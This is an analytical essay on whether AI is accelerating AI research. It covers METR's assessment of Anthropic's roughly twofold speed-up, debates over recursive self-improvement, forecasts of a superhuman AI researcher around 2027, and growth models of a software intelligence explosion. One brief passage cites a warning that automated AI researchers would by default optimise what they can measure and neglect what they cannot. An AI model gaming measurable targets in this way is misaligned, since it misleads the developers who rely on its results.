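METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside. Its team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, worked there between August 12 and October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

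METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) incorrectly gives the baseline as "a year ago".

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

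acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

Bot Mutiny reports a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ratio also depends on the assumption that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level, which gets harder to check as Anthropic's models approach the maximum score on more benchmarks.

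The result depends partly on models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, but that this pattern no longer fits when Anthropic's internal models are included.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

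Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But compute was still growing, so METR's result does not show that a software intelligence explosion could continue without that growth.

METR found that Anthropic's AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Since people were still doing that work, the doubling can't be evidence that AI had replaced them.

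Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the people who saw that evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

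Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

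These estimates are better evidence than the staff survey Anthropic relied on in February. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

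Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026. Chan and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, define work led by Claude as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. They say the share was 1% in March, and Patel says it was under 1% in February. By either account, nearly all of the increase came within about half a year.

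If Claude took over 26% of the work and needed no staff time, the same staff could get through 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much work, a 35% speed-up. For an overall speed-up of 1.7, AI would also have to help with much of the remaining work. It does help there, and Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025.

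The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Code can be longer than necessary, and experiments that lead nowhere also require code.

Anthropic also tests each new model on making a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Code that can run 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient. AlphaEvolve, working on Google's well-tuned code, saved only 1% of Gemini's training time. The test is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they could make Anthropic's own training close to 52 times faster. Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest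 and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", as planned. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

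OpenAI's researchers use agents a lot. Patel reports that use by the heaviest tenth of them rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. By November, top researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. As Emberson explains in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, these figures value the agents' work at the prices outside customers pay, which Greenblatt thought were well above developers' own costs.

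OpenAI also reports that its research agents run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds something useful. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

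Its November figures, which Udinmwen reports, show that the agents' performance is uneven and that they are still unreliable at a good deal of well-defined work. They completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

### How both sets of results can be true

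AI agents can double the speed of research without inventing anything. In a project that takes 100 days, researchers might spend 60 days writing code and running experiments, and 40 deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents cut the 60 days to 10, the project takes 50 days and research goes twice as fast. If the coding and experiments took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so research could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

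These numbers are invented, but they fit the evidence fairly well. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent all 100 days' work, and it managed the coding and experiments but not the decisions about what to try. People at Anthropic and OpenAI still do much of that decision-making themselves. Well-defined work has sped up far more than invention, and research can only go as fast as people can do the remaining work. Speeding it up beyond that limit would require AI to take over choosing what to try.

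Outside tests and measurements inside the laboratories also cover different models, and an outside test can be out of date within months. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were not the newest models by the autumn, when METR was looking at data on Anthropic's unreleased ones. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better on their task than models would have a year earlier. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

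The division between execution and invention is also less clear than the 100-day example suggests. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results, which many people would count as judgement. Each of 20 models worked on eight new research problems. The model chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. Every model used the same agent, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison.

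Sherburn's main measure is a compute multiplier. A model gets a 2 if it matches an expert's score with half the experimental compute. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem, and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small or very large.

How fast models are improving at this depends on the measure. Their compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no change in trend. This could happen if scores level off as a researcher uses more compute, because matching a slightly better score would then take much more compute. Judging by the final scores, the models seem to be getting better steadily, without a sudden leap in judgement.

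Sherburn gave the models fixed problems, while Kirgis and colleagues' agent had to work out what would count as a good answer, and failed most clearly at that. So AI may already be better than experts at choosing the next experiment when the problem and the measure of success are settled, but still poor at deciding which problem to work on or recognizing when an approach has failed. Some of the difference may also come from Opus 5.5 being newer than Opus 4.8. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model on both kinds of task.

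### How much of the automated work is data work

None of these measurements separates work on data from work on methods. Anthropic's 26% covers its research and development as a whole. Bot Mutiny notes that METR published no estimates of the acceleration, or of AI's share in it, for individual stages of training. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw Anthropic's internal metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so Anthropic may have enough information for a rough answer. OpenAI's results for training-run checks and inference code don't show how much time its agents spend on datasets or environments.

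Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, in six categories, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. These ratings are Epoch's own judgements, but developers could record and report how much of each task their agents do and how much staff time this saves.

Without such figures, METR's doubling fits both accounts. Agents may have found better training methods, as the automated search account predicts. They may also have written better tasks and graders. In that case, the largest improvements would be on well-specified tasks, the kind METR measured, because software can most easily build and check environments for them. Anthropic could test the two explanations by training models with last year's recipe on this year's data and environments, and with this year's recipe on last year's, much as Patel and Han did with small models.

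## Whether AI research can be checked as mathematics can

METR measured Anthropic's doubling mainly on well-specified tasks, whose results software can check. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research largely consists of such tasks, so AI will soon be able to do it. He came to this view recently. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate from August 2026, he was still a sceptic who expected shortages of compute and human expert data to slow AI down. By November, Patel thought AI was a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. His argument has five steps:

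1. AI has advanced fastest in fields where a program can check the answers, above all mathematics.
2. AI research also has measures that a program can check, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen.
3. AI laboratories want methods that work, and they can use one without a theory of why it works.
4. AI will therefore soon do AI research as well as the best people.
5. Automated research will then fit many years of progress into one, and because better learning methods help with almost everything, AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

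Steps 4 and 5 are separate claims. In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that today's models are still worse than people at almost everything. For example, GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects automated research to close that gap by making as much progress in a year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

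### What the mathematics results show

In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A week after Patel's essay came out, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that it is 17 million lines long. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line a second would take a person more than six months without sleep.

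Results like these are good evidence for step 1. AI research resembles mathematics in some ways, and Greenblatt told Patel in August that it might suit AI better than mathematics does. A researcher trying to make training twice as fast can see when it is halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell whether an unfinished proof is close to working. Greenblatt added that improvements in machine learning can usually be combined without interfering with each other, but this is only partly true. The improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested saved much less compute together than their separate gains implied.

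In another way, AI research is much harder to check than mathematics, because the value of a training method can change with the size of the model, whereas a correct proof stays correct. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a network design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOPs but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Davidson thinks effects like this would probably not slow an intelligence explosion much. But an automated search that relied on the smaller run could easily mistake the 10% gain for noise and discard one of the best ideas available.

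Greenblatt thinks the hardest part of AI research to check is deciding what to do in the largest experiments, because a company can run only a few of them. Training smaller models more often would give its researchers (human or AI) more practice, but each model would be less capable. He suspects companies already make this tradeoff.

Having a checkable measure also doesn't guarantee that AI can improve on it. In Epoch AI's test of invention, the models had a clear score to raise but still fell far short of the human method. Patel could fairly reply that models were failing at research mathematics not long before they succeeded.

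### Ord on asking good questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks proof is only one part of mathematics, and not the most important part. He points out that a single line of a journal page has room for more possible mathematical statements than the observable universe has particles. If a machine went through them one by one, it would almost never reach an interesting one, even if each proof took it only a microsecond. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions without looking at most of the unimportant ones. In August 2026, Ord saw very little evidence that AI could do this, or that it could open up a new field, as the inventors of probability theory did.

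He also gives a reason to expect slower progress here. Nobody has a good benchmark for the quality of a question, so developers lack the training data and automatic reward they would need to teach models to ask good questions. The history of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, shows how poor early feedback on an idea can be. The young Évariste Galois worked out its main ideas while studying equations in the early nineteenth century, and the French academy rejected his papers. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel and Sanderson estimate that the value of the idea took about a hundred years to become clear. An automatic grader that copied the judgments of experts in Galois's day would have trained a model to avoid such ideas.

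Ord tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question by counting bits, but the count leaves out the proof. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question "is this true?" already contains 199 of them, and the answer supplies the last one. Under Ord's own rule for questions that ask for an object, such as a proof, the answer includes everything needed to specify that object. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence and the proof runs to 17 million lines, so by that rule nearly all the information is in the answer. Finding good questions is a separate skill, but counting bits does not show that it is the larger part of the work.

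Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this skill, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to them unless it leads to new ideas, whereas an AI laboratory would welcome a long list of small improvements to training. His example is the Transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented two years earlier, because many people already knew that attention, a technique that lets a network draw directly on any part of a text, could make training faster and carry information across long passages.

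The reply shows that AI could do a lot of valuable AI research without asking deep questions, but not that the best AI research can do without them. The parts of the Transformer were available for two years before anyone combined them, though many skilled people would have loved to invent it. Perhaps they lacked the patience to try enough combinations, in which case a tireless AI would have found it sooner. Or perhaps, as Ord argues, the hard part was picking that combination out of thousands of others that looked just as promising in 2015. Hindsight makes the first explanation look more likely than it is, because we now know which combination to look for.

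Patel had raised a similar worry in August. Scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models improve with more compute and data, helped developers train much better models. But someone first had to decide that the question was worth asking, then train many models to see the pattern, and this work didn't immediately improve any one model. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow subject compared with mathematics, since scaling laws take only a few minutes to explain. He expects a lack of deep ideas to hold AI back less than a lack of "taste", a feel for which experiments will work and how to set them up. Taste may be easier to train than the ability to found a field, because a researcher finds out within days or weeks whether an experiment was a good choice.

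### Wu on choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu raised a different problem on the social network X. Before AI can improve a measure, somebody has to define one that stays meaningful when a powerful search optimizes for it. That definition comes mostly from data and training environments, and mistakes in them take a lot of work to fix later. Wu called this "most of the game of making AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and said Patel had skipped it by assuming that AI would automate data.

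Patel first replies that good general measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text, which is the basis of progress in pretraining. Other measures could work for any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it could discover general relativity after reading only texts written before 1700. He also argues that real improvements show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models are now useful for many other tasks.

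A simple example shows what a general measure can miss. Suppose a developer tests a new training method on a collection of unseen text, 99% of it ordinary web pages and 1% contracts that lawyers have revised during negotiations. The numbers are invented:

| Kind of text | Share of the test | Loss with old method | Loss with new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 99% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
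| Revised contracts | 1% | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| **Whole test** | 100% | **1.995** | **1.897** |

Overall loss falls by about 5%, so an automated search would keep the new method, even though it makes the model worse at predicting contracts. The developer could track contracts separately, but only after deciding that contracts matter and collecting enough of them.

Even a lower loss on contracts might not make the model a better lawyer. Loss weights every word equally, and most of a contract is standard wording. A model could get better at predicting that wording without getting better at noticing that the other side has changed a payment date. To find out whether the model had become a better lawyer, the developer would have to do the work Wu was talking about, creating realistic negotiations, correct answers and a grader that is hard to fool, much like the tasks Halluminate had deal professionals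 write.

Patel is right that pretraining has an excellent general measure, and his examples show that methods developed for one purpose often help with others. But he chose famous successes, and methods that improved only one measure are mostly forgotten. His experiment with Jerry Han also illustrates Wu's point, because the two had to replace loss with a set of tests that may have favoured some datasets.

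The general relativity test is so hard that every model would probably fail it for a long time, so the results couldn't guide a search for better models. Unfamiliar video games are more promising because they test how fast an AI learns, which would matter in almost any job. But a game is no longer unfamiliar once the AI has played it, so someone has to keep supplying new ones.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on the August debate, warns that AI systems doing AI research would by default concentrate on what they can measure. If the measures left out something important, faster research would make the omission worse.

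### Who improved the data

Wu's objection is also about where the data will come from. Patel's second reply is that most past improvements in data came from machine learning researchers who were not experts in anything else, mainly through better filtering and better AI-written text. Greenblatt had drawn the same lesson from the experiment with Han, concluding that if AI can do machine learning research, it can improve data too.

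This is convincing for pretraining, and it means Patel has largely given up the position he held in August, that GPT-3.5 could hardly have become a good programmer without human experts to write examples and build environments. To show how much such data is worth, he cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel objected that oil makes up only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He was right that something can be indispensable even if it accounts for a small share of spending, but as Greenblatt was arguing, the high price of data does not make it the main cause of progress.

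The disagreement matters most for reinforcement learning, which the experiment with Han did not cover. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build, and because AI does much of the building. He guesses that having only a quarter as much expert-made data would make little difference to AI research. Laboratories still pay large sums for expert work, which is evidence against his view, although they may be paying for convenience or for abilities outside AI research.

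Greenblatt suggested an experiment that could settle much of this. One team would take a pretrained model and train it further with today's methods and very little expert help. Another would do the same with 2024 methods and a great deal of expert help. He expects the first team's model to do quite well. One complication is that the first team would use a current model to help build its training programme, and that model's abilities already reflect years of expert data. Until someone runs a version of this experiment, Patel's second reply answers Wu on text but leaves the question of training environments open.

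### Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill on what could go wrong

Two months before his essay, Patel had approached the problem from the opposite direction. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers to imagine that 2036 arrives without superintelligence, and that neither war nor a ban is to blame. He then asked them for the most likely technical reason.

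Beren Millidge thought it would be weak generalisation. AI would master everything people put into a benchmark or environment, but something would always go wrong when it moved from simulation to the real world. People have often expected a machine that could win at chess or solve hard mathematics to change everything, and it did not. Weak generalisation would break step 5 of Patel's argument even if the other steps were right. Millidge considered it unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to new tasks.

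John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge about generalisation but put more weight on judgement. In his account, a new model amazes people for about a month, and then they notice its weaknesses. Those weaknesses limit the whole project, so a researcher does not become 100 times as productive just because a model writes far more code than a person can. Schulman thought this cycle might repeat more times than people expect. This fits well with results from inside the laboratories, where AI has sped up coding much more than research as a whole.

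Charlie O'Neill wondered how far the current recipe, Transformers plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. A million copies of an AI just 0.1% better than every human researcher could find only the improvements that exist, although many people assume they would overcome any obstacle. If the current recipe is nearly as good as possible, the copies will soon run out of improvements to find. If a much better recipe exists but looks nothing like today's, they may spend their time refining the current one, particularly if their training rewarded quick gains on familiar measures.

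Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, holds a view between these researchers' doubts and Patel's confidence. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years AI will be better than any person at the engineering needed to train models across many chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but doubts it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks easier engineering makes good ideas more valuable, because skill at carrying them out will no longer distinguish researchers from one another.

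### Why Erdil says 20% and Kokotajlo says over 50%

In late November, Patel brought together Ege Erdil, who had moved from Mechanize to Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo to discuss their odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years, which Patel summarized as 20%, and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge and that even the lower figure was high enough to need a serious plan.

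Their premises differ in three places:

- **Data.** Erdil describes a software-only explosion as one that happens with a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what AI generates for itself. Having argued since 2025 that a shortage of good data limits AI, he naturally finds this a lot to ask. Kokotajlo agrees that today's AI needs far too much data to learn things, but expects automated research to solve that problem quickly.
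- **Experiments.** The supply of chips would be fixed too, so the automated researchers would have to learn more and more from the same computing power. For an explosion, this would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzled out. Erdil sees too little evidence for that. Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.
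- **Generalisation.** Kokotajlo expects the result to be AI that learns quickly from any kind of experience, and so can take on any job. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which suggests that he expects many abilities to arrive much later than skill at research.

Fairly small disagreements on each point are enough to explain the gap. Suppose an explosion before 2029 needs three things: AI automates research in time, the research keeps accelerating on fixed resources, and the gains carry over to everything else. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 51% chance that all three happen. Someone who gives each 60% gets 22%. These are not the speakers' own numbers, but they show how two people can read the evidence in broadly similar ways and still disagree about whether an explosion is more likely than not.

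In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil says that in a 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo he was too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. That is a reason to give more weight to short timelines for checkable work. It is a weaker reason to expect the skills to transfer to other fields, because mathematics is the easiest field to check.

Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for games. How much practice the AI needs for each game could help settle the point about data. The result would support Kokotajlo's view if the AI needs only a few hours on an unfamiliar game, as a person does, and Erdil's if it needs thousands of practice runs on each game, however well it ends up playing.

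### The AI Futures Project moves its forecast to 2027

Kokotajlo's figure is close to the latest forecast from his group, the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

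The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| What the forecasters extended or assumed | Date |
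|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each added point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
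| Their own full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The six dates agree quite well, but they are not all independent. Several rely on the same few months of data from Anthropic, and the Davidson model assumes the explosion that is in dispute. The full model is also sensitive to the starting figures. When the forecasters also required it to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, its predictions moved later, because progress at that point had been accelerating less steeply than in most of the runs previously kept.

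The 1.7 figure is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his forecast") reports that Anthropic's score had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. If progress became 1.5 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused only half of the increase, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of 1.25. At the high end of the range, 2.8, with METR's guess of an 80% share, it would be 2.44, which would lead to a very different forecast.

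Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusion. They could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been so wrong. Under that model, what then apparently happened had less than a 4% chance. The model may therefore need more than a new starting point, so its new dates should also be treated with some caution.

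The first milestone, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, would confirm step 4 of Patel's argument. The second, AI that beats experts at virtually everything before 2028, again depends on generalisation, because the AI's discoveries would also have to carry over within months to work that is hard to check.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but thinks it is too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own progress, and not because of exactly where a few points fell on METR's graph. He notes that when growth is accelerating, small differences in the acceleration can move the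 date a long way.

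## Growth models with research, data and output loops

Kokotajlo's forecast requires automated research to keep accelerating while the supply of chips stays fixed. Two forces would pull in opposite directions. Better AI systems would do more research, but they would find the easiest improvements first and leave the harder ones for later. Economists compare these forces with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

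dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI can do with a given amount of compute. R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

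The ratio r = λ/β gives the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### Why r has to exceed one

While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it, R is the number of AI researchers that the company's chips can run. With the same chips, that number doubles whenever efficiency doubles, so R grows in proportion to A. Setting λ to 1 for simplicity makes β equal to 1/r, and the equation becomes

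dA/dt = A × A^(1−1/r).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(1−1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r), so each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the research.

| r | Growth rate multiplied at each doubling by | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
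|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 1.39 | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With r at 1.9, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that an infinite number of doublings would fit into 21 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real singularity. Something would stop the process first, but the equation could still describe much of the growth in efficiency before then.

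The six-month figure in the table comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They found one estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves every eight months, and another that the cost of running one halves every 3.6 months, and chose a figure in between. The first doubling after full automation would probably be faster, because there would be far more researchers.

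### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. Eth and Davidson did this for several kinds of software and got a range of 1 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects other estimates. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, got 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). An earlier estimate for computer chess was 0.83.

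Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours an explosion, but several of the ranges also include values below 1. The numbers for research effort are especially weak because Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers, which doesn't capture what fields borrow from each other. For example, language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, but researchers first developed these for image recognition.

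The rate of progress also varies widely between tasks. The compute needed to train image recognition systems to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, according to OpenAI figures that Forethought cites. For the board game Go it halved every 4 months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, although those two estimates are rougher and cover shorter periods.

A high r does not by itself support the automated search account, because Eth and Davidson count better data as part of software. In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, training recipes produced only about a third of the doublings in efficiency. If the same held for the progress behind Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, and AI could improve recipes but not data, r would be about 0.65 instead of 1.89, and software progress would slow down over time. So the case for a software explosion depends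 partly on AI being able to improve data too.

### The compute objection

AI research needs compute for experiments as well as researchers, but the calculation so far has included only the researchers. A million AI researchers waiting for the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would.

How serious the compute bottleneck is depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking carefully, for example about which ones to run, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. If they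 did, a fixed team of people could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In the boundary case, where σ equals 1, compute sets no hard ceiling but can still prevent an explosion. An explosion then requires r multiplied by labour's share of research costs to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, 1.26 and 1.89, give 0.42 and 0.63, so neither would be high enough.

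Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should respond by using much more compute per employee. The estimate of σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. It was 2.58, which means compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

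A second version of the analysis assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models kept growing. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

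Neither result is reliable. They rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption affects the second version most because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is one of the two quantities they wanted to compare. It may also push the estimate towards zero whatever the true value is. A later estimate, that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, suggests that the assumed ratio of research to training compute may have been far too low.

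### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answered the objection in a 2025 post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He first calculated how much a low σ would limit the speed of software progress. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for workers and machines in American manufacturing. If that applied to AI research, and compute and researchers mattered equally at the start, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. With σ at about 0.83, the limit would be 32 times.

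Davidson finds any limit below ten implausible. Smarter and faster researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code, and a washing machine factory has few equivalent options. The manufacturing studies also measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies often varies only about twofold, whereas it would change by many orders of magnitude in an intelligence explosion.

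His more important argument is that the number of experiments would also grow. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. With both inputs to research growing, the ceiling would rise too.

This works only if small experiments are informative enough. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because a company uses the same improvements to train a more capable top model. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed down.

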